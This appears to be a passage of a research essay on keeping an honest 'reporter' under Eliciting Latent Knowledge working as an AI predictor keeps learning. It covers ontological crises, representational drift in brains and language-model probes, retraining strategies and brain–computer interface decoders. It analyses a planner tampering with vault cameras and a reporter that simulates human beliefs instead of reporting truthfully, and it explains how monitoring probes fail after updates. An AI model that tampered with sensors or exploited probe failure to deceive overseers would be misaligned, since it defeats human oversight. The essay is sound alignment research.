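The AI running a vault in daily use would keep learning after its developers had trained a reporter for it, and so would a brain-like AGI. Christiano and colleagues set this case aside. Comparing their report with older work, they say they narrowed the problem to training a generative model with gradient descent and did not consider "ontological crises" or "utility rebinding" as the agent learns. They call this mostly a difference in framing. In a footnote they add that a real predictor may have to train in rounds, on increasingly sophisticated plans, and that they don't think this changes any of the dynamics they discuss.

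They would be right if somebody found a complete solution. A method that finds the honest reporter for any predictor would also work on next month's predictor, so developers could run it again after every update. Updates matter more if the method is imperfect. After each update, the vault relies on a reporter that was trained on an earlier predictor, and each time developers retrain the reporter, gradient descent could produce the human simulator instead.

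### Ontological crises

The older problem concerned an agent's goals. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes the crisis an agent faces when it replaces its ontology, the set of states and objects that make up its model of the world, and its goal may have no clear meaning in the new one. In the paper's example, an agent that knows classical physics has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, its new ontology may contain no atoms.

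Programmers can avoid the crisis by defining the agent's goal in terms of percepts, which are what its sensors report. The set of possible percepts stays the same when the agent's beliefs change. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, works this way. De Blanc finds the approach unsatisfactory because builders care about what happens in the world, and an agent may manipulate the signal that stands in for it. The SmartVault's planner has this kind of goal, since it scores footage. Its goal would remain well defined even if the predictor's physics changed completely, but the planner would still freeze the camera.

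De Blanc proposes translating the new ontology into the old one. He considers models with a finite number of hidden states. Let T₀ˣ hold the old model's probabilities of moving from state to state after action x, and A₀ its probabilities of each observation in each state. T₁ˣ and A₁ are the same for the new model. The method looks for a map φ, which turns each new state into a probability distribution over old ones, and a map φ⁻¹ in the other direction, which need not be an exact inverse. It picks the pair that minimises

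Σ [ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) ] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹),

with the sum taken over actions x, and D standing for the KL divergence, added up over the columns of the matrices. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra factor in each of the last two terms, which doesn't fit the sizes of the matrices. This version follows de Blanc's description in words.) Each model should be able to simulate the other. One translates a state into the other model, takes an action there, translates the result back, and should get roughly what the original model predicts. If U gives the value of each old state, then U applied after φ gives the value of each new one. A reporter that reads the old states could carry over in the same way.

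De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. In the best of ten runs, the method matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and the new middle square with the old second and third squares, with a probability of about one half each. The agent therefore still walks to the right-hand end.

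This goal was easy to carry over because the agent can see when it has reached the end. If the goal had been to stand on the second square from the left, the same map would have given the middle square about half the value of the second square.

Christiano and colleagues point out that the method is open to their usual counterexample. Suppose the vault is in state X, in which somebody has tampered with the sensors so that everything looks like state Y. The best map sends X to Y, rather than to "a situation in which the sensors look like Y", because Y exactly reproduces what the human model predicts. The translation between ontologies then becomes a human simulator. De Blanc did not claim a general solution, and described his method as ad hoc and too computationally demanding for large ontologies.

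In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) posed the problem of specifying an agent that would use vast computing power to make as much diamond as possible. *Ontology identification* describes what happens when such an agent makes a scientific discovery. Its programmers know about atoms but not nuclei, so they define diamond as carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. When the agent discovers nuclear physics, common sense suggests that it should treat atoms with six-proton nuclei as carbon and keep making diamond. The page calls this utility rebinding and says no one had even a candidate formula for it. Physics alone also can't determine whether carbon-14, which has six protons but two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, should count toward the goal.

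Fixing the ontology in advance doesn't solve the problem. If the agent can consider only universes made of classical atoms, the simplest explanation it can find for quantum experiments is an enormous computer, built of atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls the agent's camera. The agent then cares about diamonds in the imaginary universe that contains the computer. Similarly, if developers stopped a vault's predictor from forming new concepts, its "diamond" variable might no longer track the object on the pedestal.

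Such crises can occur without new physics. According to the page, an agent will probably find a more efficient way of representing diamonds long before it discovers what diamonds are ultimately made of. Programmers who had inspected the model to attach a goal to the old representation might have to inspect it again after every such shift, as might developers who had attached a reporter.

### Four ways a predictor can change

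A predictor can **recode** its existing beliefs. If ARC's translator locates the diamond by comparing nodes 38 and 187, and an update moves the same information to nodes 52 and 190, the forecasts stay the same but the translator's answers become meaningless. When the brain's code changes gradually while behaviour stays the same, neuroscientists call it representational drift.

It can also learn **new facts** that fit its old concepts. Suppose the predictor has one node for every point in space, and learns that robbers have dug a tunnel under the vault. The nodes keep their meaning, so a translator that searches every point will find the diamond in the tunnel. A reporter that learned only from episodes inside the room might miss it. New facts also give the planner new options. Once the predictor learns that an innocent-looking series of memory accesses corrupts the camera's memory, the planner's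 next search can include those accesses in a plan. The translator doesn't need to change, but the owner now depends on it more.

**New concepts** are harder because the old translation may have nothing left to refer to. The predictor might split "the camera is working" into one variable for the lens and sensor and another for the software that transmits the picture. A translator that still reads only the first variable will report a working camera while the software plays old footage. The predictor might also merge two concepts, as Shimi's lazy predictor does when it reuses its diamond variable for the fictitious diamond in a permanently faked feed.

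The world model might instead drop a concept. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that makes long-term predictions from alien principles of sociology that never mention individual people. A vault's predictor could similarly forecast robberies without a variable for any robber. Christiano and colleagues worry more about messy changes that people wouldn't recognise as abstractions. They consider it just as bad if a node stays but its meaning changes, or worse if people don't notice.

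Finally, the predictor can build **inner models** while it runs, which ARC calls "learned learning". Halfway through forecasting a robbery, it might train a special-purpose model of the drill and the door. The translator would then have to find and translate a new model during each forecast, and so solve a small version of ELK every time. ARC fears that the reporter will instead learn to train an inner reporter that answers as a human would. ARC calls this the "meta-human-simulator".

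The predictor might also use a "cognitive scratchspace", such as pen and paper or a calculating device, to run algorithms that develop knowledge of their own. We would then have to look for its knowledge in at least two places. None of this requires changing the predictor's parameters, so freezing them at deployment doesn't guarantee that its world model will stay the same.

### How far a probe can fall behind

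Recoding is the easiest change to quantify. Suppose a probe has to distinguish episodes with tampering from equally likely episodes without it. In the predictor's activations, the two kinds of episode form two clouds, with means at +2 and −2 along some direction and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A linear probe along this direction with its threshold at zero is right with probability Φ(2) = 97.7%, where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t.

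Now an update turns the coding direction by an angle θ, and nobody retrains the probe. Measured along the probe, the means lie at plus and minus 2 cos θ, and the noise is the same as before. Therefore

accuracy = Φ(2 cos θ).

The last column applies the same probe to a search that includes 10,000 tampering plans:

| Rotation | Accuracy of the old probe | Tampering plans missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 97.7% | 228 |
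| 17° | 97.2% | 279 |
| 35° | 94.9% | 507 |
| 60° | 84.1% | 1,587 |
| 90° | 50.0% | 5,000 |

A newly trained probe would be right 97.7% of the time in every row, because the predictor still holds all the information. A rotation of 35 degrees costs the old probe less than three percentage points of accuracy but more than doubles the number of missed plans, which matters more to a planner that searches for misses. (Even the unrotated probe would be far too weak to protect a planner like the SmartVault's.)

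An arbitrary recoding would usually give a result close to the worst row. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a common width for a language model's activations, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/64, so the old probe's accuracy would be within about one percentage point of chance.

The clouds can also move without turning. If both shift by 4 in the negative direction, the tampering episodes have a mean of −2 and the honest ones a mean of −6. The clouds are still the same distance apart, but the old probe now misses 97.7% of the tampering. The AUROC stays the same because it depends only on how often tampering episodes score higher than honest ones, so an unchanged AUROC doesn't show that an old alarm threshold still works.

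The same calculation applies to values attached to a representation, as in Byrnes's plan for brain-like AGI. If the value is a weighted sum of neural activity and the weights stay fixed, a concept keeps only half its intended value once its representation has rotated 60 degrees, and none at 90.

### Why the human simulator can survive an update

ARC designed its specificity penalty to favour the translator over the human simulator because only the translator depends on one particular predictor. If the predictor keeps learning, this difference can instead favour the human simulator, because every update replaces one predictor with another.

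Suppose an update recodes the latent state z as g(z) but leaves the forecasts alone. Let D be the decoder that turned latent states into video before the update, and D′ the one that does so afterwards. With T for the translation and I for the human's inference, as before,

old translator on the new state: T(g(z)), which generally differs from T(z)

human simulator on the new state: I(x, a, D′(g(z))) = I(x, a, D(z)).

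The human simulator's answer stays the same as the world model changes because the predictor's training keeps the decoder matched to the latent state. A mismatch would make the forecasts worse. Nothing in the predictor's loss does this for the translator. The human simulator shares this stability with AIXI's goals because both refer only to what the sensors show, which is also why tampering can fool both.

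This argument depends on the reporter having access to the predictor's current decoder. If the human simulator has learned its own way of reconstructing the video from z, a recoding breaks it too. MuZero has no decoder, and in a joint-embedding model an update to the encoder can change how the observations themselves are encoded. In a brain-like AGI, a human simulator might read the variable for "my supervisor believes the diamond is safe", which can drift like any other variable. The asymmetry is therefore strongest in ARC's own agent and could disappear in a brain-like one.

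The human simulator also depends on two things that the translator can mostly ignore, which are the form of the footage and the beliefs of the people who label it:

| What changes | Direct translator | Human simulator with access to the decoder |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor recodes its beliefs | Has to learn the new code | Keeps its training score |
| The predictor learns new facts | Mostly keeps working | Keeps its training score, but new tricks may fool it |
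| The predictor changes its concepts | Needs a new translation | Keeps its training score |
| The predictor builds an inner model | Has to find and translate it | Keeps its training score |
| The owner installs an infrared camera | Can still read the diamond's position | Has to learn how people read infrared footage |
| The labellers learn about fake screens | Already gave the right answers | Has to copy the new beliefs |

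These entries are inferences from how the two reporters work, and nobody has tested them on a trained agent.

### When retraining favours the human simulator

Suppose developers respond to every update by retraining the reporter on new easy episodes. If they start from scratch each time and collect enough labels, updates favour neither the translator nor the human simulator. Both can reach a perfect score on the new predictor, so the choice between them still depends on factors such as which is simpler. If each retraining instead starts from the previous reporter, repeated updates can make honesty less likely over time. For example, if each retraining has an independent 2% chance of producing a human simulator, the chance that the reporter is still honest after 50 updates is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. This assumes that training never turns a human simulator back into a translator, which seems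 likely while the simulator makes no mistakes on easy episodes, since training then has nothing to correct.

Developers can also favour the human simulator without meaning to. Suppose they keep nine honest translators and one human simulator, and after each update discard any reporter whose accuracy on easy questions has fallen below 90%. If an update turns the relevant directions by 60 degrees, the translators fall to about 84% and the developers discard them all. The human simulator's score hasn't changed, so it looks like the only reliable reporter. Training one reporter to work with many versions of the predictor creates similar pressure, because it rewards the generality that ARC's specificity penalty was meant to discourage.

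Fine-tuning the old reporter is less clear-cut. Suppose that adapting the translator to each new predictor requires a change of size 200 in the reporter's parameters, while switching to a human simulator requires a single change of size 1,000. A procedure that minimizes the change needed to fix today's errors will keep the translator through 50 updates, because 200 is less than 1,000 each time. One that minimizes the total change over all 50 updates will switch, because keeping the translator would require a total change of 10,000. Gradient descent is closer to the first procedure, since it doesn't account for later updates. It would still be likely to switch if the predictor's concepts changed so much in one update that adapting the translator required a change larger than 1,000. Developers who reward reporters for needing little maintenance are effectively selecting for the smallest total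 change.

A shortage of labels could have the same effect. A translator may have to relearn the codes for hundreds of concepts after an update, and a few new labels will cover only some of them.

Retraining could help the honest reporter if the predictor's code stays fairly stable while the cameras or the labellers change. For example, people briefed on fake screens would relabel some old episodes. A human simulator that had learned their earlier beliefs would then make mistakes that the honest reporter wouldn't. But the honest reporter would lose this advantage once the human simulator had been trained on the new beliefs.

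### Drift in brains

Animals show that a learned system can perform well while its internal code changes. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* describes a study by Driscoll and colleagues (2017), which followed neurons in the posterior parietal cortex of mice running a T-shaped maze. The mice had already learned the task almost perfectly, but the places in the maze where the neurons responded most gradually changed. A decoder trained on one day's recordings did worse the further away in time the test recordings were, as an old probe does when a code rotates.

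Researchers have also found drift in the hippocampus, the visual cortex and the olfactory cortex, where Schoonover and colleagues reported it in 2021. In *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*, Peters, Hope and colleagues (2026) tracked more than 110,000 neurons in four cortical regions over 47 days. They describe cortical neurons' responses to places as changing continuously over days and weeks.

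Some of this change may have causes other than recoding. *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift* (Sadeh and Clopath, 2022) points out that an animal's level of arousal also strongly affects its neural activity. If a mouse is calmer one day than another, its neurons may respond differently to the same picture even though the code for the picture hasn't changed.

The brain areas that read a drifting code somehow keep working. *Stable task information from an unstable neural population* discusses one possible explanation, which is that the activity may drift mainly in directions that don't affect the readout, a "null coding space". A linear probe's output wouldn't change if the activity drifted only at right angles to the probe's direction. But the parietal decoders did get worse, so at least some of the drift there affected what they read.

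The reader could also adapt. Micou and O'Leary (2026), in *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout*, found that measured drift differs from a Gaussian random walk, in which small random steps accumulate steadily. They also show that if small groups of cells change abruptly while the rest stay the same, an adaptive reader can use this pattern to remain more stable. For instance, if the signals from five neurons in a hundred suddenly become inconsistent with those from the other 95, the reader can infer that the five have probably drifted.

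It would matter to the asymmetry argument whether codes close to the senses are more stable than codes further in. There is some evidence for this in smell. *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* reports fairly stable responses to odours over months in the bulb, the first part of the brain to process smell, whereas responses in the olfactory cortex, which receives the bulb's signals, drift. *Wider Than the Sky* describes this cortex as having no orderly map like those of vision and hearing.

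But distance from the senses can't be the whole explanation. *Stimulus-dependent representational drift in primary visual cortex* found that a neuron's responses to one kind of stimulus could stay stable while its responses to more natural scenes changed. A reporter might similarly keep answering some questions correctly while failing on others that depend on the same part of the network.

In Byrnes's model, the Thought Assessors would have to keep up with a cortex that keeps changing, and they can because they keep receiving corrections. Every meal, for example, can correct the Assessor that predicts a sweet taste. A reporter can be corrected in the same way on easy questions. On hard questions, nobody can correct it when the world model's encoding changes, so the owner has to hope that the corrections on easy questions also fix its answers to the hard ones.

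### Probes on updated language models

Researchers can test this more directly in artificial networks by training a probe, updating the network and applying the probe again. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports one set of fine-tuning runs in which the direction a newly fitted probe would use turned by up to about 90 degrees. The original probe stopped flagging harmful outputs, even though they were still separable from harmless ones.

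An old probe can fail even if the model's weights never change. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) examines prompt tuning and prefix tuning, which adapt a language model by training extra inputs instead of its own weights. A probe trained on the original states scored between 0.77 and 0.83 on them, where 1 is perfect, but between 0.16 and 0.73 on the adapted states. Padding of the same length also made the probe worse, so its failure doesn't show that the model had learned a new representation of the task. A vault's reporter might fail for a similar reason, such as a history of footage longer than any it saw in training.

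A change in an old probe's reading can also be ambiguous. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses frozen probes as one measure of what fine-tuned models believe. The probes worked before fine-tuning, with AUROCs of 0.947 and 0.966 on held-out data from the original models. If a reading later changes, the model's belief may have changed, or the model may now encode the same belief differently.

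The most encouraging results come from *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026). Tsatsos trained probes to detect harmful requests in four base models with roughly 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a distilled model, which had learned from reasoning examples written by a stronger model. The test prompts used the same alarming words in harmless and harmful requests, such as killing a Python process and killing a person.

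The direction that separates the two kinds of request turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On a second set of prompts, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053. In the distilled models, rotation alone would have left the old probes with 82–86% of the separation between the classes, but they kept 88–98%. The size of the rotation didn't predict the change in accuracy. The calculation above assumes equal noise in every direction, which real activations don't have, so we can't tell from the angle alone how much a probe will lose.

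These were single, moderate updates to models that kept the same architecture and vocabulary. Tsatsos left out models trained further by reinforcement learning alone because the available ones had hardly changed, with cosine similarities of at least 0.9998 between old and new activations. A predictor that learns for years could change much more, and could also replace its concepts, which a test with one fixed label doesn't measure.

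It is also unclear what the surviving probes detect. On the prompts with matched wording, the probes beat a classifier given only the text by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUROC, so they detected more than alarming words. On the second set the advantage was sometimes as small as 0.03, and the probes flagged 29–42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Tsatsos concludes that they partly detect the appearance of harm. Such a probe could survive an update for the same reason the human simulator does, because a prompt sounds just as alarming whichever model processes it.

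## Which training strategies survive continued learning

ARC designed its training strategies for a predictor that has finished learning. If the predictor keeps learning, an update can break a reporter without affecting the labels and penalties used to train it, or affect them without breaking the reporter. Whether a strategy survives depends on which of its parts refer to the predictor's latent state and which refer to the vault or to people.

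### Labels that outlive the predictor

Human labels describe the vault, so developers can reuse them when an update changes how the predictor encodes its beliefs. Each episode's record contains the earlier footage, the actions, the later footage, a question and a person's answer. Developers can run the new predictor on the old episodes to get a new latent state for each, then train a new reporter on the old answers. This takes computation but no new labelling.

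New facts cause more trouble. Suppose 20 of 100,000 stored episodes contain a trick that neither the labellers nor the predictor recognised. At first, the direct translator and the human simulator both answer "no tampering", matching the labels. Once the predictor learns how the trick works, the translator contradicts those 20 labels, which are wrong, while the human simulator contradicts none. Christiano and colleagues suggested rechecking the labels that most influence a reporter's disputed answers, but if the predictor keeps learning, this would have to be done regularly.

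Having a trusted operator stage tampering, or giving the labellers AI assistance, helps only as long as people keep up with the predictor's concepts. Imitative generalization is less sensitive to updates to the predictor. It searches for a better human model using the footage alone, so changes in how the predictor encodes what it knows don't affect it, but the search has to run again when the footage starts to show new things.

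### Penalties that developers have to recalculate

A penalty on complexity can favour the honest reporter at first but stop doing so as the world model keeps learning. Suppose the honest reporter takes 10,000 bits to describe, the human simulator takes 15,000, and each update to the world model adds 200 bits to the honest reporter. After 25 updates the two are equally complex, and a reporter trained from scratch after the next update would probably be a human simulator.

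Penalizing computation time may hold up better, since a predictor that has learned more has also done more inference for the translator to reuse. The penalty on late variables depends on the order of the predictor's computations. If the predictor learns a shortcut that forecasts the picture before it has worked out what happens in the room, the human simulator can use that early forecast and avoid the penalty.

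The specificity penalty is the most closely tied to one predictor. In this example with invented numbers, the penalty is the predictor's size plus the implausibility C of the answers, minus the best alternative's total, plus the reporter's size:

| Reporter | Predictor's size | C | Best alternative | Reporter's size | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translator, before the update | 1,000 | 0 | 900 | 50 | 150 |
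| Human simulator, before | 1,000 | 0 | 300 | 40 | 740 |
| Old translator, after | 1,020 | 700 | 900 | 50 | 870 |
| Human simulator, after | 1,020 | 0 | 300 | 40 | 760 |
| Refitted translator, after | 1,020 | 0 | 915 | 50 | 155 |

Before the update, the penalty strongly favours the translator. Afterwards, the old translator gives implausible answers and has a higher penalty than the human simulator until developers refit it. The best alternative depends only on the reporter, so any change to the reporter requires a new search.

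Christiano and colleagues would run this search alongside ordinary training and reuse the alternative predictor from one step to the next. This saves computation and prevents the reporter from lowering its penalty by making the search too hard. If the predictor never stops learning, the search has to run indefinitely.

Consistency checks carry over more easily because they depend on what people expect of the world. A diamond that is in the room after ten minutes should usually be there after eleven, however the predictor represents diamonds. But the check for strange correlations also depends on how the predictor's forecasts differ from human ones. Before the predictor learned that certain memory accesses corrupt the camera, it might have forecast, as people would, that the diamond looks safe in about 2% of episodes with those accesses, so there would have been nothing to test. Once it forecasts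 50%, the human simulator's answers show a strange correlation. Developers can find out which correlations to penalise by running the reporter on many episodes, without new labels.

Unfortunately, a reporter that has learned to *look* consistent can also keep working as the world model learns, because it relies mainly on a model of human expectations, which haven't changed.

Christiano and colleagues also consider using consistency to fill in part of the reporter. For a predictor that models the world in terms of quarks, training might specify only that diamond is some configuration of quarks that is rare, occurs in the earth's mantle, and is hard and sparkly. A search would then find a function of the predictor's variables that fits this description. This approach seems well suited to a changing predictor, because developers could keep the description and repeat the search after each update.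 But "what people believe is a diamond" may fit the description just as well. Training would have to exclude the human simulator, and Christiano and colleagues don't know whether there is a way to do that.

None of this helps much if the predictor builds a new inner model in the middle of a forecast, since developers can't retrain the reporter before it answers. Christiano and colleagues sketch possible remedies. Imitative generalization might learn to locate the inner model, so that people could apply an ELK solution to it directly. Training might require each answer to come with a certificate, which is evidence that a sound procedure produced it. Or a penalty might work unchanged at both levels, for example by leading an inner reporter to read early variables too. They don't find this last possibility particularly plausible for any penalty they consider.

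The table gives a verdict on each strategy, including the main prize proposals. The verdicts are based on how the strategies work, because no one has tested them experimentally on a continually learning agent.

| Strategy | Still works after an update | What developers must redo | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted operator, AI-assisted labels | Most stored answers | Answers that new knowledge calls into question | People can't stage or label the new attacks |
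| Imitative generalization | The improved human model, if the predictor only recodes | The search, when the footage shows new things | The best model drops human concepts |
| Penalty on complexity | The measure of complexity | Training the reporter | Translation becomes more complex than simulation |
| Penalty on computation time | Possibly a growing advantage for translation | Timing on the new predictor | The translator must decode a new inner model each time |
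| Penalty on late variables | The principle | Tracing the order of computation | The predictor foresees the picture before the facts |
| Specificity | Nothing without recalculation | The whole penalty | A short description identifies the predictor |
| Consistency checks | Human expectations | Measuring where forecasts and expectations differ | The reporter learns to look consistent |
| Filling in from a description | The description | The search for a matching function | Human beliefs fit the description too |
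| Usefulness to a second AI, compression | The list of questions | Training the second model | The reporter hides a code, or the compressor simulates a human |
| Continuity, limited access | Very little | The measure of distance, or the choice of variables | Recoding moves or scatters the facts |
| Causal interventions | People's judgement of what should follow | The search for the smallest change | The reporter reads a planted signal |
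| Reasons, anomaly detection | The trusted episodes | The explanation of the predictor's behaviour | Ordinary episodes start to look anomalous |
| Several reporters, each with a veto | The rule | Updating every reporter | One update breaks all the honest ones |

### Freezing and refitting

Leaving a reporter unchanged while the predictor learns requires no labels or retraining, but the reporter may stop working as soon as the predictor changes how it represents the world.

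How long a reporter lasts may depend on where it reads. *Represented but misread* (2026) examined probes for information about the authorship of texts, before and after language models went through post-training (the further training that follows learning from raw text). Probes at the positions of the text itself carried over with little loss. The average loss was at most 0.15 in d′, which measures how many standard deviations separate two groups, although the largest single loss was 0.54. Probes carried over less well at the position where the answer forms. A vault's reporter might therefore last longer if it read the variables the predictor uses to take in the scene, but those variables may mostly represent appearances.

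Developers could freeze the predictor too. The reporter would then keep matching it, apart from any inner models, but the vault's AI would learn nothing about new methods of robbery.

A frozen pair could still be useful alongside one that keeps learning. Suppose a plan freezes the camera using a trick the predictor has just learned. The old predictor hasn't learned the trick, so it forecasts that the camera will show the theft, while the new one forecasts that it will show the diamond. The disagreement shows that the plan depends on something learned since the reporter was last trustworthy. A real defence based on new knowledge would also cause a disagreement, so the owner would have to reject some good plans or find another way to check them.

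Developers can instead refit the reporter by collecting episodes that people can follow, having people answer questions about them, computing the new latent states and training the reporter again. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* compared probes that stay frozen, probes that change continuously with the language model, and probes fitted from scratch after each change. Whether the probe was refitted mattered more than how it was refitted. In that setting, though, people can recognise the harmful outputs the probes are meant to detect.

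Suppose a reporter covers 500 concepts and needs 200 labelled answers about each, or 100,000 in total. At five minutes each, they would take one person about 8,300 hours, or four years of full-time work. If the predictor changed every week and developers collected all the answers again each time, they would need about 208 full-time labellers. If they reused old answers and only 25 concepts needed new ones, each update would require 5,000 answers and about 420 hours, which ten or eleven people could manage in a week.

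The labels also have to become more accurate as they accumulate, because the human simulator can copy any systematic mistake in them. If developers add 5,000 labels to their collection at every update, it grows by 250,000 over 50 updates, and the tolerable error rate falls below 1 in 250,000.

### Training the reporter with the world model

Developers could avoid separate refits by training the predictor and the reporter together:

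joint loss = prediction loss + β · reporter loss,

where β sets how much the answers count. Each training step uses new footage and, when available, a human label, and adjusts both parts. If a recoding would break the reporter, the joint loss gives the predictor a reason to keep its facts where the reporter can find them. The cost is a constant supply of labels, and probably slightly worse forecasts if β is large.

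The joint loss also rewards changes to the predictor that make human simulation easier. The predictor could develop an easily read variable for what the labeller will believe, and a reporter that used it would answer the training questions perfectly. Christiano and colleagues say it seems almost inevitable that a jointly trained reporter would reuse the predictor's model of people. Sharing parameters with the predictor would let the reporter learn from fewer labels, but they advise against sharing them for the same reason. Developers could stop the reporter's loss from changing the predictor, but the reporter would then have to adapt by itself each time the predictor's knowledge was recoded.

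The Alignment Research Center considered a more ambitious version, in which the predictor itself uses the translation. Partway through a forecast, the predictor would translate its state into human concepts. A separate AI that reasons in those concepts would do part of the work, and the predictor would translate the result back. If this saved computation only when the translation was accurate, ordinary prediction training would keep the translation accurate after every update.

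But the predictor could get useful work out of the second AI in other ways. It could describe an imaginary computer in the corner of the vault that runs exactly the calculation the predictor needs, and whose output affects what happens next. The second AI would then do that calculation while reasoning about the computer.

### Carrying answers from one predictor to the next

Alignment of latent states avoids new labels, at least for recoding. Developers keep a copy of the old predictor and run both versions on the same episodes, which gives an old state zᵢ and a new state z′ᵢ for each. They then fit a matrix W that turns new states back into old ones:

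W = the matrix that minimises Σ ‖W z′ᵢ − zᵢ‖², summed over the episodes.

The old reporter can then answer from Wz′. With 4,096 variables in each state, W has about 17 million entries, and developers need at least 4,096 episodes to determine it. This takes little effort compared with human labelling. If the update was a linear recoding, the old reporter gives the same answers as before.

If the predictor has also learned something, W may remove it. In an episode with the memory trick, the new state represents tampering but the old one doesn't. The fit penalises any difference between W's output and the old state, so it trains W to turn the new predictor's knowledge back into the old predictor's mistake. Developers can reduce this problem by fitting W only on simple episodes that both predictors represent correctly. A linear map may then translate "tampering" correctly in new cases, if the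 new predictor represents new tricks the same way as old ones. But it can't translate a new concept that the old predictor had no variable for.

A chain of reporters is more flexible. Before an update, the old reporter answers many questions, including some that no person could answer. Developers then train the next reporter to give the same answers from the new predictor's states. The prize proposal for a sequence of reporters doesn't require one reporter to label data for the next. Both approaches have trouble with entirely new ways of predicting, but labelling also passes each reporter's mistakes to the next.

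Suppose each step corrupts 1% of the answers. If the errors are independent and nobody corrects any, the share never corrupted after n steps is 0.99ⁿ. This is 90% after 10 steps, 61% after 50 and about 37% after 100. Some corrupted answers may become right again by accident. If every error flips a yes-or-no answer, then

share correct after 100 steps = (1 + 0.98¹⁰⁰) / 2 ≈ 57%,

which is not much better than guessing. To keep 99% of the answers uncorrupted for 100 steps, the error rate would have to fall to about 0.01% per step.

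The errors may well not be independent. If the same 1% of answers went wrong at every step, 99% would remain correct. It would be worse if the errors fell mostly on hard questions. If hard questions made up 5% of the total and all the errors fell on them, each step would corrupt a fifth of their answers. After ten steps, only about 11% of the hard answers would be uncorrupted, and the reporter would have lost nearly all the answers it was meant to provide. Its overall accuracy would hide this loss, because more than 95% of all answers would still be uncorrupted.

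The chain also has its own version of the human simulator, a reporter that predicts what its *predecessor* would have answered. The new predictor may detect tampering that the old one missed, in which case the old reporter's label is wrong and this simulator fits the training data better than a direct translator does.

### Holding back updates until the reporter passes

Developers could let a new predictor learn in the background while the old one runs the vault. They would prepare a reporter for the new predictor, test it on secret episodes with known answers, and deploy the two together only if the reporter passed. Until then, the vault would run on older knowledge, and developers would have to make new test episodes so that reporters don't learn the old ones.

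If a reporter catches all of 3,000 staged tampering plans, developers can be about 95% confident that its miss rate on plans of that kind is below 1 in 1,000. Even at that rate, a planner that considers a million plans can easily find one that the reporter misses. Testing many reporters weakens the evidence further. If each bad reporter has a 5% chance of passing and developers test 20 of them, with independent results, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

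The choice of test episodes matters more than their number, because a simulator of the best-informed humans would pass tests that use ordinary episodes or tampering staged by a trusted operator.

In a simulated vault, the true answer is known even when everyone who watches the footage is fooled. The Alignment Research Center discussed using simulations as a source of training data, but worried that a reporter might translate honestly in the simulation and not in the real world. For the same reason, a reporter that passes a simulated test might still fail in the real world. But the test could reject reporters that fail in the simulation, so holding back updates is useful alongside any of the other methods.

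### How brain–computer interfaces keep up

Engineers already maintain systems that read changing neural signals. An intracortical brain–computer interface records neurons through electrodes implanted in the brain, and a decoder turns their activity into commands, so that a person with paralysis can move a cursor. According to *Using adversarial networks to extend brain computer interface decoding accuracy over time*, the recorded signals can turn over within days or even a few hours. Some of this turnover comes from tiny movements of the electrodes rather than changes in the brain's code, but the decoder has to handle both.

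Pun, Khoshnevis and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring instability in chronic human intracortical neural recordings*, followed two people who used fixed decoders. They measured the angle between the direction to the target and the direction in which the decoder moved the cursor. For one participant, T11, this error averaged 26.8° over the first 93 days and 88.4° from day 100 to day 142, close to the 90° that random movement would average. For the other, T5, it rose from 39.6° to 58.8° within 28 days. Both decoders recovered briefly during the decline.

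The standard remedy is to ask the user to move towards known targets, then retrain the decoder on the resulting data. Gürel and Mehring (2012) point out in *Unsupervised Adaptation of Brain-Machine Interface Decoders* that this interrupts normal use and that performance can keep declining between retraining sessions.

*Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces* (Wilson, Stein et al., 2025) compared ways to avoid these sessions, using 73 recordings from T5 over five years. The decoder's weights differed by about 41° within a session and 71° after a week or two. One method aligns the new neural activity with the old, much as W does for the predictor's states. Another, PRI-T, infers from the cursor's path which target the person was probably aiming for, and retrains the decoder on the inferred targets.

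On pairs of days where the old decoder still worked reasonably well, both methods reached about 90% of the score achieved with true targets. Both failed when the code had rotated by more than about 90°. Wilson and colleagues therefore simulated 60 days of use and compared a single jump from the first day with a chain of daily updates:

| Method | Average time to reach a target on day 60 |
|---|---|
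| Fixed decoder | 9.6 seconds |
| Alignment directly to day 0 | 8.6 seconds |
| PRI-T, starting from the day-0 decoder | 7.9 seconds |
| Alignment in a daily chain | About twice as long as with true targets |
| PRI-T in a daily chain | 1.5 seconds |
| Daily retraining on true targets | 1.5 seconds |

A chain of small steps worked much better than one large step, which supports the idea behind a sequence of reporters. But alignment accumulated errors. In another simulation, Wilson and colleagues let the decoder drift at least 70° out of line before applying each method. Even with more data, alignment did not remove the existing error, and at best it avoided adding more. PRI-T reduced the error to far below its starting point.

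PRI-T then ran for a month with only one participant, T5, and no supervised retraining. It generally outperformed alignment and a fixed decoder, especially when the neural code had changed most. The fixed decoder partly recovered, from 6.8 seconds per target on day 14 to 3.6 seconds on day 28, so real drift may be less regular than simulated drift.

PRI-T works because the user watches the cursor and steers it back when it moves the wrong way. The corrected path reveals the intended target, so an inaccurate decoder still produces the evidence needed to improve it, as long as the user can reach some targets.

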